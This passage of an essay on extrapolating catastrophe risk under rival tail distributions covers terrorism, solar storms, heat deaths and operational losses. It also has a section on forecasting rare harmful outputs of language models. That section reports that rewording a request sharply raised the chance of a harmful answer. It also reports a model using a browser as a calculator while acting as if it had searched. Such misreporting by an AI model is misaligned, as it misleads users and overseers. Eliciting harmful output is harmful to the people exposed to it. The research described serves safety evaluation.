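Taleb then asks how many observations it takes to match the reliability of 30 Gaussian ones. The published answers use the shortcut n = 30^(1/(1 − κ)), which doesn't follow from the definition. Setting M(n)/n equal to its Gaussian value gives n = 30^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ)), and the numbers are smaller:

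| Distribution | Taleb's figure | From the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Student t, α = 3 | 120 | 44 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 543 | about 60 |
| Pareto, α ≈ 1.14 (the "80/20 rule") | over a billion | roughly a million |

Estimating an average takes only one and a half to two times as much data when α = 3, but when α is close to 1 it takes far more than any record of catastrophes contains.

Cooke and colleagues wanted a measure that requires neither a threshold nor a finite mean. To calculate their obesity index, draw four values at random and sort them. The index is the probability that the smallest and largest together exceed the two middle ones:

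Ob(X) = P(X₁ + X₄ > X₂ + X₃, given X₁ ≤ X₂ ≤ X₃ ≤ X₄)

The condition holds exactly when the gap between the top two values is larger than the gap between the bottom two. For a uniform distribution, either gap is equally likely to be larger, so the index is 0.5. For an exponential, it is 0.75, because the top gap is on average three times the bottom one. Fatter tails generally push the index towards 1. To estimate it from real data, one draws many sets of four values from the record and counts how often the condition holds.

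The index is easy to estimate, but it can rank tails in the wrong order for extrapolation. Cooke and colleagues point out that a Weibull distribution with shape 1/4 (a stretched exponential) has a higher index than a power law with α = 1. But the power law gives higher probabilities far enough out in the tail. They also considered the probability that the largest value is more than twice the second largest. For a pure power law, this probability is 2^(−α) at any sample size, but each data set has only one such pair, and they found the estimates very inaccurate.

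### One bank and three models

Whether wealth is lognormal or Pareto matters for extrapolation, though it may not matter for averages. Taleb argues instead that this old debate has little practical importance, because a lognormal with a large σ behaves much like a power law.

Between 2008 and early 2017, an international bank recorded 324 losses in a category that includes fines for misconduct. In *Semi-Nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events* (2021), Chen and Cosslett fitted three distributions to the 43 largest: the generalized Pareto, the lognormal, and the log-logistic, which has a fat tail. The largest loss was 17.1 in their scaled units. The bottom row of the table comes from their paper, and the other two rows are calculated from their fitted parameters.

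| Share of tail losses below this size | Generalized Pareto | Log-logistic | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 26 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| 99.9% | 1,014 | 143 | 36 |

At the 90% level, the lognormal gives the largest loss of the three models. At 99.9%, which at this bank's rate of loss means about once in 215 years, the generalized Pareto figure is 28 times the lognormal one. The log-likelihoods are 42.4, 41.7 and 41.3, so the data are only 2.9 times as probable under the best-fitting model as under the worst. If the log-likelihood gap kept growing at the same rate, the bank would need about 190 tail losses, or 40 years of records, before the data favoured the generalized Pareto over the lognormal by 100 to 1.

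Chen and Cosslett think that standard distributions fail here because the losses come from a mixture of processes. They propose passing the losses through a flexible polynomial before fitting a standard distribution. They tested this on losses simulated from a mixture of thin and heavy tails. As they moved the threshold, the generalized Pareto's 99.9% estimate ranged from about 27,000 to 96,000, while the estimate from one of their flexible models stayed between 16,900 and 17,800.

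That stability is useful to a bank, but it doesn't show that the estimate is correct. The largest simulated loss was about 16,600, so the flexible model may be following the largest observation. On the real data, Chen and Cosslett prefer their model partly because its capital estimate is "intuitive", meaning about as large as the bank's total losses in the category. This judgement about what the answer should be would seem just as reasonable if the tail were much fatter.

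### Whether theory can choose

Knowledge of the process that generates the events might identify the tail when the records cannot. Several well-known mechanisms produce fat tails, or tails that look fat over a wide range.

The simplest is multiplicative growth. If something grows by random percentages for a fixed time, its size is roughly lognormal. If it instead grows steadily at rate g from size 1 and has a constant chance h per unit of time of stopping, the probability that it is still growing at time t is e^(−ht). It reaches size x at time ln x / g, so

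P(X > x) = e^(−h·ln x / g) = x^(−h/g)

If an event grows exponentially at rate g and stops at random at a constant rate h, its final size follows a power law with α = h/g. A fire that spreads exponentially until rain happens to stop it would follow this rule. The type of tail therefore depends on what ends the growth, which may be harder to observe than the growth itself.

Suppose each case of a disease, or each failure in a power grid, causes R further ones on average. When R is exactly 1, the probability that an outbreak exceeds n cases falls as n^(−1/2), which is a very fat tail. When R is a little below 1, this probability follows the same power law up to about 2/(1 − R)² cases in the simplest model, and then falls exponentially.

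Networks can have fat tails through preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. In the version Wang studies, each new node brings m links and chooses an existing node with probability proportional to its number of links plus a constant a. The tail index is then 2 + a/m. If the probability grows slower than linearly with the number of links, the tail becomes a stretched exponential instead.

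In self-organised criticality, a system drives itself to the point where R is about 1. The standard example is a sandpile built up grain by grain. While the slope is shallow, an added grain moves little sand, so the slope steepens. Once it is too steep, avalanches flatten it. The pile therefore stays near a critical slope, where one grain can set off an avalanche of almost any size, up to the whole pile. Some researchers explain earthquakes and forest fires this way.

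Stumpf and Porter, in *Critical Truths About Power Laws*, argue that most reported power laws have neither statistical support nor a convincing mechanism. All the mechanisms above can produce a power law, so finding one in the data is poor evidence for any particular mechanism. The sum of many independent quantities with infinite variance also tends to have a power-law tail, whatever process produced them. Mitzenmacher, in a survey cited by *Bitcoin's Power Law*, argues that small changes to a model of growth or attachment can turn a power law into a lognormal.

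Part of the objection is overstated. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Stumpf and Porter as writing that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws failed statistical testing, and disputes this by citing the work of Clauset and colleagues. In that work, 17 of 24 passed, although the lognormal remained a plausible alternative in most of those cases.

The argument from shared mathematics has also had successes. Physics World's *pondering the power law* cites phase transitions, in which seemingly unrelated materials change phase in exactly the same way. But physicists can repeat those experiments at controlled temperatures, and no one can repeat a century of wars.

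Theory helps most when researchers can measure the mechanism separately from the sizes of the events. With contagion, for instance, they can estimate R by tracing who infected whom. If R is 0.9, the simple model puts the cut-off at about 200 cases, and an outbreak of 20,000 is practically impossible, however straight the log-log plot of small outbreaks looks. If R is 0.99, the cut-off rises to about 20,000 cases. To rule out an outbreak of that size, researchers would have to know R to within a few hundredths, and R would have to vary no more than that between outbreaks.

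## Terrorist attacks, solar storms and heat deaths under rival tails

When neither records nor theory can identify the tail, researchers can still fit several and compare the estimates. These differ by a factor of two or three for some catastrophes and by a factor of hundreds for others.

### Attacks on the scale of 9/11

Clauset and Woodard asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given the other attacks in a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Their threshold for a catastrophe was 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York. The next largest attack, a set of truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq in August 2007, killed about 500 people.

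About 8% of the attacks killed ten or more people. Above ten deaths, a power law with a tail index of 1.4 passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.40), but the data could not separate it from a lognormal or a stretched exponential. Clauset and Woodard therefore made an estimate with each:

1. They removed 9/11 from the data, so that it could not help to predict itself.
2. They drew a new list of the same length at random from the remaining attacks, with some attacks appearing several times and others not at all. Such a list is called a bootstrap sample, and it stands in for another history that the same process might have produced.
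3. They fitted the tail to this list. If k attacks lie in the tail and F is the fitted probability that one of them kills fewer than 2,749 people, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − F^(k+1). The extra 1 replaces the attack they removed.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

| Tail | Chance per attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
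| Power law, threshold refitted each time | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law above 10 deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential above 10 deaths | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal above 10 deaths | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

With the same threshold, a catastrophe is three times as likely per attack under the power law as under the lognormal. Clauset and Woodard conclude that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, and this holds under every tail they tried. But they tried only heavy tails, so they did not test whether it also holds under thin ones.

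The estimate depends about as much on how the attacks are grouped as on the choice of tail. International attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, make up 12% of the list but have a tail index of only 0.93. On their own they give a 48% chance of a catastrophe, compared with 30–35% for all attacks together. Both estimates can't be right, because the full list includes every international catastrophe. Their intervals overlap, but pooling different kinds of attack may well hide some of the risk. When Clauset and Woodard fitted each type of weapon separately, the overall chance rose to 56%, with an interval of 34–84%. Their headline range of 11–35% leaves these figures out.

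They also forecast the chance of at least one such attack between 2012 and 2021, this time including 9/11 in the data. The forecast depends on how many deadly attacks happen each year, so they tried three scenarios. The middle one, the "status quo", assumes that deadly attacks continue at their 2007 rate.

| Tail | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
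| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No single attack in those ten years killed as many as 2,749 people. Under the status quo scenario, this outcome had a probability of 0.807 with the lognormal and 0.539 with the power law, so it favours the lognormal by only about 1.5 to 1. Someone who thought the two models equally likely in 2012 should now put the lognormal at 60%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than seven such decades in a row. The evidence would be stronger if attacks were more common than in 2007, with a ratio of 6.4 to 1 at 10,000 attacks a year.

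The result also depends on what counts as one attack. In August 2014 Islamic State killed thousands of Yazidis in villages around Sinjar. If a database counted that campaign as a single attack, the attack would probably pass the threshold, and the evidence would then favour the power law by 0.461/0.193, or about 2.4 to 1.

Several statisticians who commented on the work suggested more flexible tails, such as the generalized Pareto. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, answered that flexible tails risk overfitting, especially when a higher threshold leaves fewer events to fit. They also gave the power law some priority because it was the only tail with published mechanisms for the sizes of terrorist attacks.

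The argument from mechanism seems weak here. Clauset and Woodard grant that researchers still disagree about which mechanism, if any, is correct, and an unconfirmed mechanism hardly seems to justify choosing 30% over 11%. Their other suggestion, to look for rival mechanisms and test them, is more promising.

### Geomagnetic storms

Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field strongly enough to damage power grids. Physicists measure the disturbance with the Dst index, which records in nanotesla (nT) how far the field near the equator drops. More negative values mean stronger storms. The index goes back to 1957, and the strongest storm since then, in March 1989, reached −589 nT. The Carrington storm of 1859 was larger, with estimates from about −850 to −1,760 nT.

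Riley's 2012 forecast, the best known, extends a power law and gives a 12% chance per decade of another solar storm like that of 1859. *Solar extreme events* (2015) compares this with an independent assessment of essentially the same information, which gave 3%. These correspond to return periods of about 80 and 330 years. The paper also argues that a straight power law must overestimate the risk, since traces of past bursts of solar particles suggest that the tail bends downward, but it gives no better estimate. A rate based on just two past extreme events is 0.016 per decade, with an uncertainty range of 0.003 to 0.09.

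Later estimates are no closer together. *Extreme solar events* (2022) lists return periods for a storm of −850 nT that range from 49 to 333 years, with a median of 93. The longest comes from a lognormal distribution. The estimates it lists for the 100-year storm range from −542 nT under a lognormal with an upper limit to −1,100 nT under a power law.

The most useful comparison in that review is between two tails that Gopalswamy fitted in 2018. Under a power law, the 100-year storm is −774 nT and the 1,000-year storm −1,470 nT. Under a modified exponential they are −603 and −845 nT. A pure power law through the first pair has a tail index of about 3.6. A pure exponential through the second pair falls tenfold with every 242 nT. These two curves give the following return periods:

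| Storm | Power law | Exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −603 nT | 41 years | 100 years | 2.4 |
| −850 nT | 140 years | 1,050 years | 7.5 |
| −1,470 nT | 1,000 years | about 380,000 years | 380 |

The last exponential figure is rough because the fitted curve was not a pure exponential. Still, the ratio rises from 2.4 just past the 1989 record to several hundred at 2.5 times the record.

*The Sun and Space Weather* (2022) shows similar fits and calls the storm of 1859 "clearly" a 1,000-year storm, whether it reached −850 or −1,600 nT. By the figures above, that label fits a storm of −850 nT only under the exponential, and one of −1,600 nT only under the power law. Under the power law, a storm of −850 nT would be a 140-year storm, and under the exponential, one of −1,600 nT would be far rarer than a 1,000-year storm. The estimate also depends on the size of the 1859 storm, because even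 if the power law is right, a storm of −1,760 nT is about 14 times rarer than one of −850 nT.

Some forecasters choose a tail for reasons other than how well it fits the data. In *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (2012), the measured probabilities bend downward on a log-log plot up to −200 nT, the highest level considered. The paper nevertheless extrapolates to −1,700 nT along a straight line with a fixed slope of −2.5, because earlier work had found power laws for large solar and terrestrial events. The extrapolation may be correct, but its estimates for extreme storms come mostly from that earlier work.

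The newest estimate, by contrast, puts a limit on how strong a storm can be. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the hourly index from 1957 to 2014 and places the limit at about −851 nT. Under this model, a storm of −1,000 nT is impossible, whereas the power law above makes it a 250-year storm. The paper cites as support recent reconstructions that put the 1859 storm near −900 nT, with a range of −850 to −1,050, but most of that range is past the proposed limit. The paper describes the uncertainty in the limit as wide, so the data don't rule out a somewhat higher limit, or perhaps none.

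### Deaths from heat

Matthews and colleagues extrapolate the death tolls of extreme weather in *Discovering catastrophic weather risks* (*Nature Sustainability*, September 2026). The record covers 2000 to 2025, according to Down To Earth's *The coming years may bring catastrophic weather that could be ‘far worse’* (2026). A few events account for most of the deaths. Cyclone Nargis killed almost 140,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, more than twice as many as the other 675 deadly tropical cyclones of the period combined. The deadliest heatwave, in Europe in 2003, killed about 70,000.

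According to *The Deadliest Weather Is the Kind We Have Never Seen* (King's Global Affairs, 2026), extending the curve implies that a heat disaster twice as rare as that of 2003 would kill nearly 300,000 people. A once-in-500-years disaster would kill tens of millions under the crudest extrapolation and around 200,000 under the most cautious. Matthews and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

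The higher figure implies a tail index α of about 0.48 if halving the probability multiplies the deaths by about 4.2, since 2^(1/α) ≈ 4.2. A tail with this index is extremely fat and has an infinite mean. The 2003 heatwave was the worst in 26 years. If it counts as a once-in-26-years event, a once-in-500-years event is 19 times rarer and would kill 70,000 × 19^(1/0.48), or roughly 30 million people, which agrees with the "tens of millions".

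The cautious figure of 200,000 deaths is only 2.9 times the toll of 2003. A power law would need a tail index of about 2.8 to rise so slowly. The two extrapolations start from the same record and extend to events only 19 times rarer, but their death tolls differ about 150-fold.

The extreme curve can't hold indefinitely, because at once in 10,000 years it gives more than ten billion deaths, more than the number of people alive. This doesn't show where the curve bends, and 30 million deaths would be physically possible in a world of eight billion. Matthews and colleagues have a more direct reason for concern, which doesn't depend on the tail of the death tolls. Even without further warming, the hottest days in Paris, London, Frankfurt and similar cities could be about 10 degrees hotter than the peak of 2003. About three million people over 65 live in those cities, and many of them could not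 keep a safe body temperature in such heat.

The summer of 2026 provides an early but poor check on the two tails. *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves* (Beament, 2026) reports an estimate of just over 50,000 heat deaths in 854 European urban areas, compared with 28,000 in 2003. (The higher toll of 70,000 for 2003 covers more than these areas.) An event 1.8 times as deadly as 2003's should be 1.3 times rarer if α = 0.48 and about 5 times rarer if α = 2.8. Seeing one 23 years later fits the fatter tail somewhat better. But the 2026 figure covers a whole summer with several heatwaves, whereas most of the 2003 deaths fell within a fortnight. The researchers also attribute almost two-thirds of the 2026 deaths to climate change, so the two summers are not draws from the same distribution.

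### Rare outputs of language models

Nobody can wait 500 years to check a forecast of heat deaths. Forecasts of harmful outputs from AI language models are easier to check, because researchers can make them from a small sample of queries and then run a much larger one. These forecasts are also useful to developers, who test a model on thousands of queries before release, after which users may send it billions a day.

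Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that looks safe after one try may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance p the query's elicitation probability. Since p cannot exceed 1, they convert it to a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

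A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, and a p of one half gives 0.37. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose one test query in 100 scores above −2.2, an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.7, a probability of 0.4%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest expected score by 0.5, so one query in 100,000 should score above −0.7, a probability of 13%. This is more than 30 times the highest probability the test was likely to find.

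Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen with tens of thousands. Most of the trials measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores. They call this the lognormal method because it treats −ln p as lognormal. The table converts their average errors into factors.

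| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Lognormal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 240 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20 | 330 |

The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better, though its typical error was still large, at 50-fold. It also erred more often on the safe side, underestimating the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal method. In a smaller trial that measured the model's answers by repeated sampling, the typical error in the highest probability was about 1.5-fold.

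It would be a mistake to put the whole gap down to the shape of the tail. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores, while the rival uses the average and spread of all of them. In the example above, a bell curve that passes through the same two points puts one query in 520,000 above −0.7, instead of one in 100,000. That is a fivefold difference, not one of several hundred. Most of the lognormal method's error probably comes from fitting the middle of the distribution and hoping that the tail follows. Larger tests did not help: as the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, its average error in the share of queries grew from about 2,000-fold to 11,000-fold. (The larger tests also had rarer targets, which may explain part of this.)

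Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the errors in Gumbel-tail forecasts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The forecast is too low if the true tail is fatter than an exponential, or if real use includes a rare kind of query that the test happens to lack. For all eleven models they tried, the method underestimated the highest chance that a reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low when extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050.

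A rare kind of query can look ordinary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often small models answer harmful requests. They altered a copy of each model to make harmful answers common, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This let them measure a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. When they reworded a question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from one model rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

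Angell and colleagues also report that their measurements on one set of queries predict the worst case on another. But the second set was only 2.3 times as large, and they randomly split reworded versions of the same questions between the two sets. The result is therefore weak evidence for the accuracy of forecasts at a thousand times the scale.

Other researchers avoid assuming the shape of the tail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They attribute most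 of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Counting can also miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get further by working in stages. They sample prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth, four stages reach a one-in-10,000 event. With as few as 200 tries, they could estimate how often a model writes extremely long replies. Their method removes the need to assume a shape for the tail. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use.

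### Distance beyond the data

In all these cases, the gap between the tails compounds with distance beyond the data. In the language-model example, the two curves meet at one query in 1,000. Where the straight line reaches one in 100,000, they differ fivefold. The straight line predicts that one query in ten million will produce harm about half the time, while the bell curve predicts one in 2.5 billion, a 250-fold difference. A service that handles a billion such queries a day would receive 100 this dangerous each day under the straight line, but only one every two or three days under the bell curve.

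For a power law and a lognormal, the growth follows a simple rule. Suppose that they have the same probability and the same slope on a log-log plot at some size x₀. For a larger size x, the ratio between them is approximately

exp[(ln(x/x₀))² / (2σ²)]

where σ is the lognormal's spread. Because the logarithm is squared, doubling the distance on a log scale raises the ratio to the fourth power. Clauset and Woodard's tails differ threefold at 2,749 deaths. If they part at 500 deaths, the size of the next largest attack, they differ about 80-fold at 15,000 deaths. If they already part at 100 deaths, the difference at 15,000 is about 12-fold. The threefold gap at the scale of 9/11 is therefore no guide to how much the tail matters for an attack with a nuclear or biological weapon.

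How much the choice of tail changes an estimate depends on which tails are compared, as well as how far the event lies beyond the record. The choice changes the estimate only threefold for a threshold 5.5 times the next largest terrorist attack, but by a factor of hundreds for a solar storm 2.5 times the 1989 record. For attacks, the alternative to the power law is a lognormal, which diverges from it slowly, while for storms it is an exponential. If all the candidates are heavy-tailed and the event is within a few times the record, the choice will often matter less than the number of attacks a year or how one groups them. If a thin tail is also plausible, the choice can change the estimate a hundredfold at little more than twice the record.

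The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in probability or in event size. Under a power law, a threefold error in the probability changes the event size at a given return period by a factor of 3^(1/α). The change is about 36% for the solar storms, with α near 3.6, and tenfold for the heat deaths, with α near 0.48.

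## How a bounded or saturating response thins a tail

Forecasters often have records of a cause, such as wind speed, when they need the probability of an effect, such as damage. The two can have quite different tails. A response function gives the size of the effect for each size of the cause. If the effect Y = S(X) always rises with the cause X, then Y exceeds y exactly when X exceeds the input that produces y, written S⁻¹(y):

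P(Y > y) = P(X > S⁻¹(y))

The response changes the sizes of events but not their probabilities. If it saturates, meaning that it flattens as the effect nears its maximum, an enormous input has only slightly more effect than a large one, so the output has a thinner tail than the input.

### Fat-tailed causes and S-shaped responses

Taleb (2013), in *Where Do Thin Tails Come From?*, used this fact to explain why so many quantities in nature have thin tails. The usual explanation begins with many small independent steps, which add up to a bell curve, and treats fat tails as exceptions that need a special mechanism such as preferential attachment. Taleb starts from the other end:

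1. In the absence of limits, the causes that act on organisms and structures have power-law tails.
2. Organisms and structures respond to these causes along an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling.
3. The effects that people observe are therefore thin-tailed, even when the causes are fat-tailed.

Taleb gives several reasons for doubting the usual explanation. Many things move in jumps, which a sum of small steps does not produce. Uncertainty about error rates can also generate power laws. And human heights and weights nearly follow a bell curve, although it is hard to find a random walk behind them. The last point is weak, because geneticists explain height as the sum of many small contributions from genes and upbringing, and the central limit theorem applies to such a sum even without a random walk.

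The second premise comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where a dose-response curve shows the effect of each dose of a drug or poison. A tiny dose of poison does almost nothing, the harm then rises quickly, and beyond a lethal dose more poison makes no difference. Any smooth curve has to steepen as it leaves a floor and flatten as it approaches a ceiling. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) calls a curve that does both a sigmoid. It also notes that smoothing a sudden step gives a sigmoid. If animals die at different threshold doses, the share that die rises along a sigmoid as the dose increases, even though each animal's response is all or nothing.

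The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve:

S(x) = a / (1 + e^(−bx + c))

Here a is the ceiling, b sets the steepness, and the response reaches half its maximum at x = c/b. Taleb also sums several such curves, some with a negative a, so that the response can fall after its peak, as it does for a medicine that helps at moderate doses and harms at high ones.

### The distribution of the output

Suppose the input X has density f. To find the density g of the output, first solve y = S(x) for x:

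x = [c + ln(y/(a − y))] / b

A small interval of outputs around y comes from an interval of inputs that is wider by the factor dx/dy = a/(b·y·(a − y)). The two intervals have the same probability, so

g(y) = f([c + ln(y/(a − y))]/b) · a/(b·y·(a − y)), for 0 < y < a

Outside this range g is zero, so the output has a finite mean, variance and higher moments, even if the input has none of these.

Taleb simulated a million values from a Student t with α = 3 and a scale of σ = 2, and passed them through several response curves. He compared the tails using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. The inputs had a sample kurtosis of 86, and the outputs had sample kurtoses of 8.8, 4.1 and 4.2. The true kurtosis of the input distribution is infinite because α is below 4, so another million draws could easily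 give a number very different from 86.

An output with low kurtosis can be far from a bell curve. With the plain logistic curve (a = 1, b = 1, c = 0) and the same input, the formula for g gives a kurtosis of about 1.6, below the 1.8 of a uniform distribution. The density is U-shaped, with a value of 0.74 in the middle of the range and 2.4 at 99% of the maximum, and 35% of outputs fall in the top or bottom tenth of the range. As σ rises, the output concentrates near the floor and the ceiling, and the kurtosis falls towards 1, the lowest value possible. Falling kurtosis here is a sign that more inputs are producing the maximum effect.

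With a smaller scale of σ = 0.02, nearly all inputs fall where the curve is almost straight, and the output has a kurtosis of about 67 despite its ceiling. A ceiling always removes the fat tail from the formula, but the observed effects look thin-tailed only if inputs reach the flat part of the curve reasonably often. The ceiling on the size of wars or epidemics, for example, can be far above anything on record.

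### An S-curve with no ceiling

A response does not need a ceiling to thin a tail. Taleb also constructs a curve that turns a Student t into an exact Gaussian. It matches the two distributions probability by probability. If a fraction p of inputs lies below x, the response γ(x) is the value that a fraction p of Gaussian outcomes lies below:

γ(x) = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

F is the cumulative distribution of the input and Φ that of the Gaussian. For a Student t with α = 3 and scale 1, and a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the curve gives:

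| Input | Chance of a larger input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 3.07 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.98 |

An input of 1,000 is a hundred times larger than an input of 10, but the response to it is not quite twice as large. The response keeps rising without bound, roughly as √(2α·ln x).

This is mathematically correct but poor evidence about nature, because the same recipe turns any continuous distribution into any other. Taleb mentions that a curve that steepens in both directions does the reverse, turning thin tails into fat ones, and could be used to model cumulative advantage. To show that saturation produced an observed bell curve, one would have to measure the response separately and find that it has the right shape. Taleb does not do this, and the paper is labeled a "Very Preliminary Version" on its title page.

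### Whether fat tails are the default

The first premise is an empirical claim, and Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, provide a partial test. They applied one fitting method to several natural hazards and compared power laws with lognormals:

| Data | Best description |
|---|---|
| Californian earthquakes, impact fireballs | power law with no upper cut-off |
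| Earthquakes worldwide | two power laws joined together |
| Rainfall, tropical cyclones | power law over a limited range |
| Wildfires, karst sinkholes | truncated lognormal (wildfires may also follow power laws over some ranges) |

The sizes of these hazards vary enormously, which is broadly consistent with Taleb's premise. But Corral and González found an unbroken power law in only two of the cases, and they limit their conclusions to the data sets they analysed.

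Thin tails can also arise without saturation. The number of atoms that decay in a block of uranium in a minute has a thin tail because the atoms decay independently, and no response curve flattens the count. So it seems that removing limits does not always leave a power law. Whether a cause has a fat tail depends on how it arises.

Although this premise fails, saturation can still produce thin tails, because a bounded response gives a bounded output whatever the input. But the broader suggestion that thin tails in nature generally come from saturation does not hold.

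### What other responses do to a power law

If the input follows the pure power law P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1, the rule at the start of this section gives the output's tail directly.

| Response | P(Y > y) | Tail of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Y = kX | k^α · y^(−α) | fat, with the same index α |
| Y = X^c | y^(−α/c) | fat, with index α/c |
| Y = e^X | (ln y)^(−α) | fatter than any power law |
| Y = ln X | e^(−αy) | exponential, with rate α |
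| Y = √(ln X) | e^(−αy²) | Gaussian-like |
| Y = X/(1 + X) | ((1 − y)/y)^α | bounded, with a ceiling of 1 |

A response that grows as a power below 1 thins the tail but leaves it fat. Household consumption may be an example. Hu cites evidence that American consumption has a tail index of around 3, compared with about 1.5 for wealth. If consumption were an exact power of wealth, it would have to grow as the square root of wealth, since 1.5/0.5 = 3. Hu's own estimates for Germany are 4.1 for consumption and 1.6 for wealth.

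Two households with the same wealth can spend different amounts, and Hu proves a result that allows for this. If consumption among the rich never falls below some fixed fraction k of wealth, then everyone with wealth above y/k consumes more than y, so P(Y > y) is at least P(X > y/k) = k^α · y^(−α). Consumption then cannot have a thinner power-law tail than wealth. For its tail to be thinner, the richest households must spend a share of their wealth that shrinks towards zero. Standard economic models that rule this out cannot reproduce the pattern in the surveys. Similarly, if a disaster's harm stays above a fixed fraction of the size of the event, however small, its tail is at least as fat as the event's.

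Taking logarithms thins the tail much more, to the exponential that the Hill estimator relies on. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) shows the same for a transformation that behaves like a logarithm only for large values, and notes that the resulting tail is no thinner than exponential. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) applies this to electricity networks, where the number of outages in a large event has a heavy tail but its logarithm has a light one. Earthquake magnitude is a logarithmic measure of energy, so earthquakes have a roughly exponential tail in magnitude and a fat one in energy. If harm grows with the original quantity, it can still have a fat tail even when the logarithm of that quantity has a thin one.

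Convex responses, which get steeper as the input grows, generally fatten tails. Squaring an input with α = 3 gives an output with α = 1.5, so an input with finite variance produces an output with infinite variance. A convex response that eventually becomes linear, such as an insurance claim above a fixed deductible, leaves α unchanged. Squaring can also make a thin tail heavier. If X is exponential with rate λ, X² has the tail e^(−λ√y), a stretched exponential, which is heavy but not fat.

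Turning a thin tail into a fat one takes a much steeper response. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* quotes a theorem that a response whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit cannot turn a light tail into a heavy one. According to *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022), even a polynomial response cannot turn an exponential-type tail into a power law. An exponential response can, as when a fire spreads exponentially until rain happens to stop it.

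### Probability near the ceiling

*Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2022) puts simple sigmoids in a "benign class" because their output is "necessarily thinner tailed" than their input. This is true when the input is unbounded, and it makes the average output easier to estimate. But the maximum output may still be a catastrophe. If the output is the share of a city that a disaster destroys, a thin tail only means that the share cannot exceed 100%.

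Take a logistic response with a midpoint of 10, a slope of b = 1 and a maximum of 100%. Compare three inputs that each have a 1% chance of exceeding 10: a power law with α = 2, an exponential, and a Gaussian-like input whose probability falls as e^(−kx²). To cause at least 99% of the maximum damage, the input has to exceed

10 + ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 14.6

The power law's chance of this is 1% × (10/14.6)², or 0.47%. The same calculation for the other inputs and damage levels gives:

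| Damage of at least | Input needed | Power law | Exponential | Gaussian-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 0.67% | 0.36% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 14.6 | 0.47% | 0.12% | 0.0055% |
| 99.9% | 16.9 | 0.35% | 0.042% | 0.0002% |

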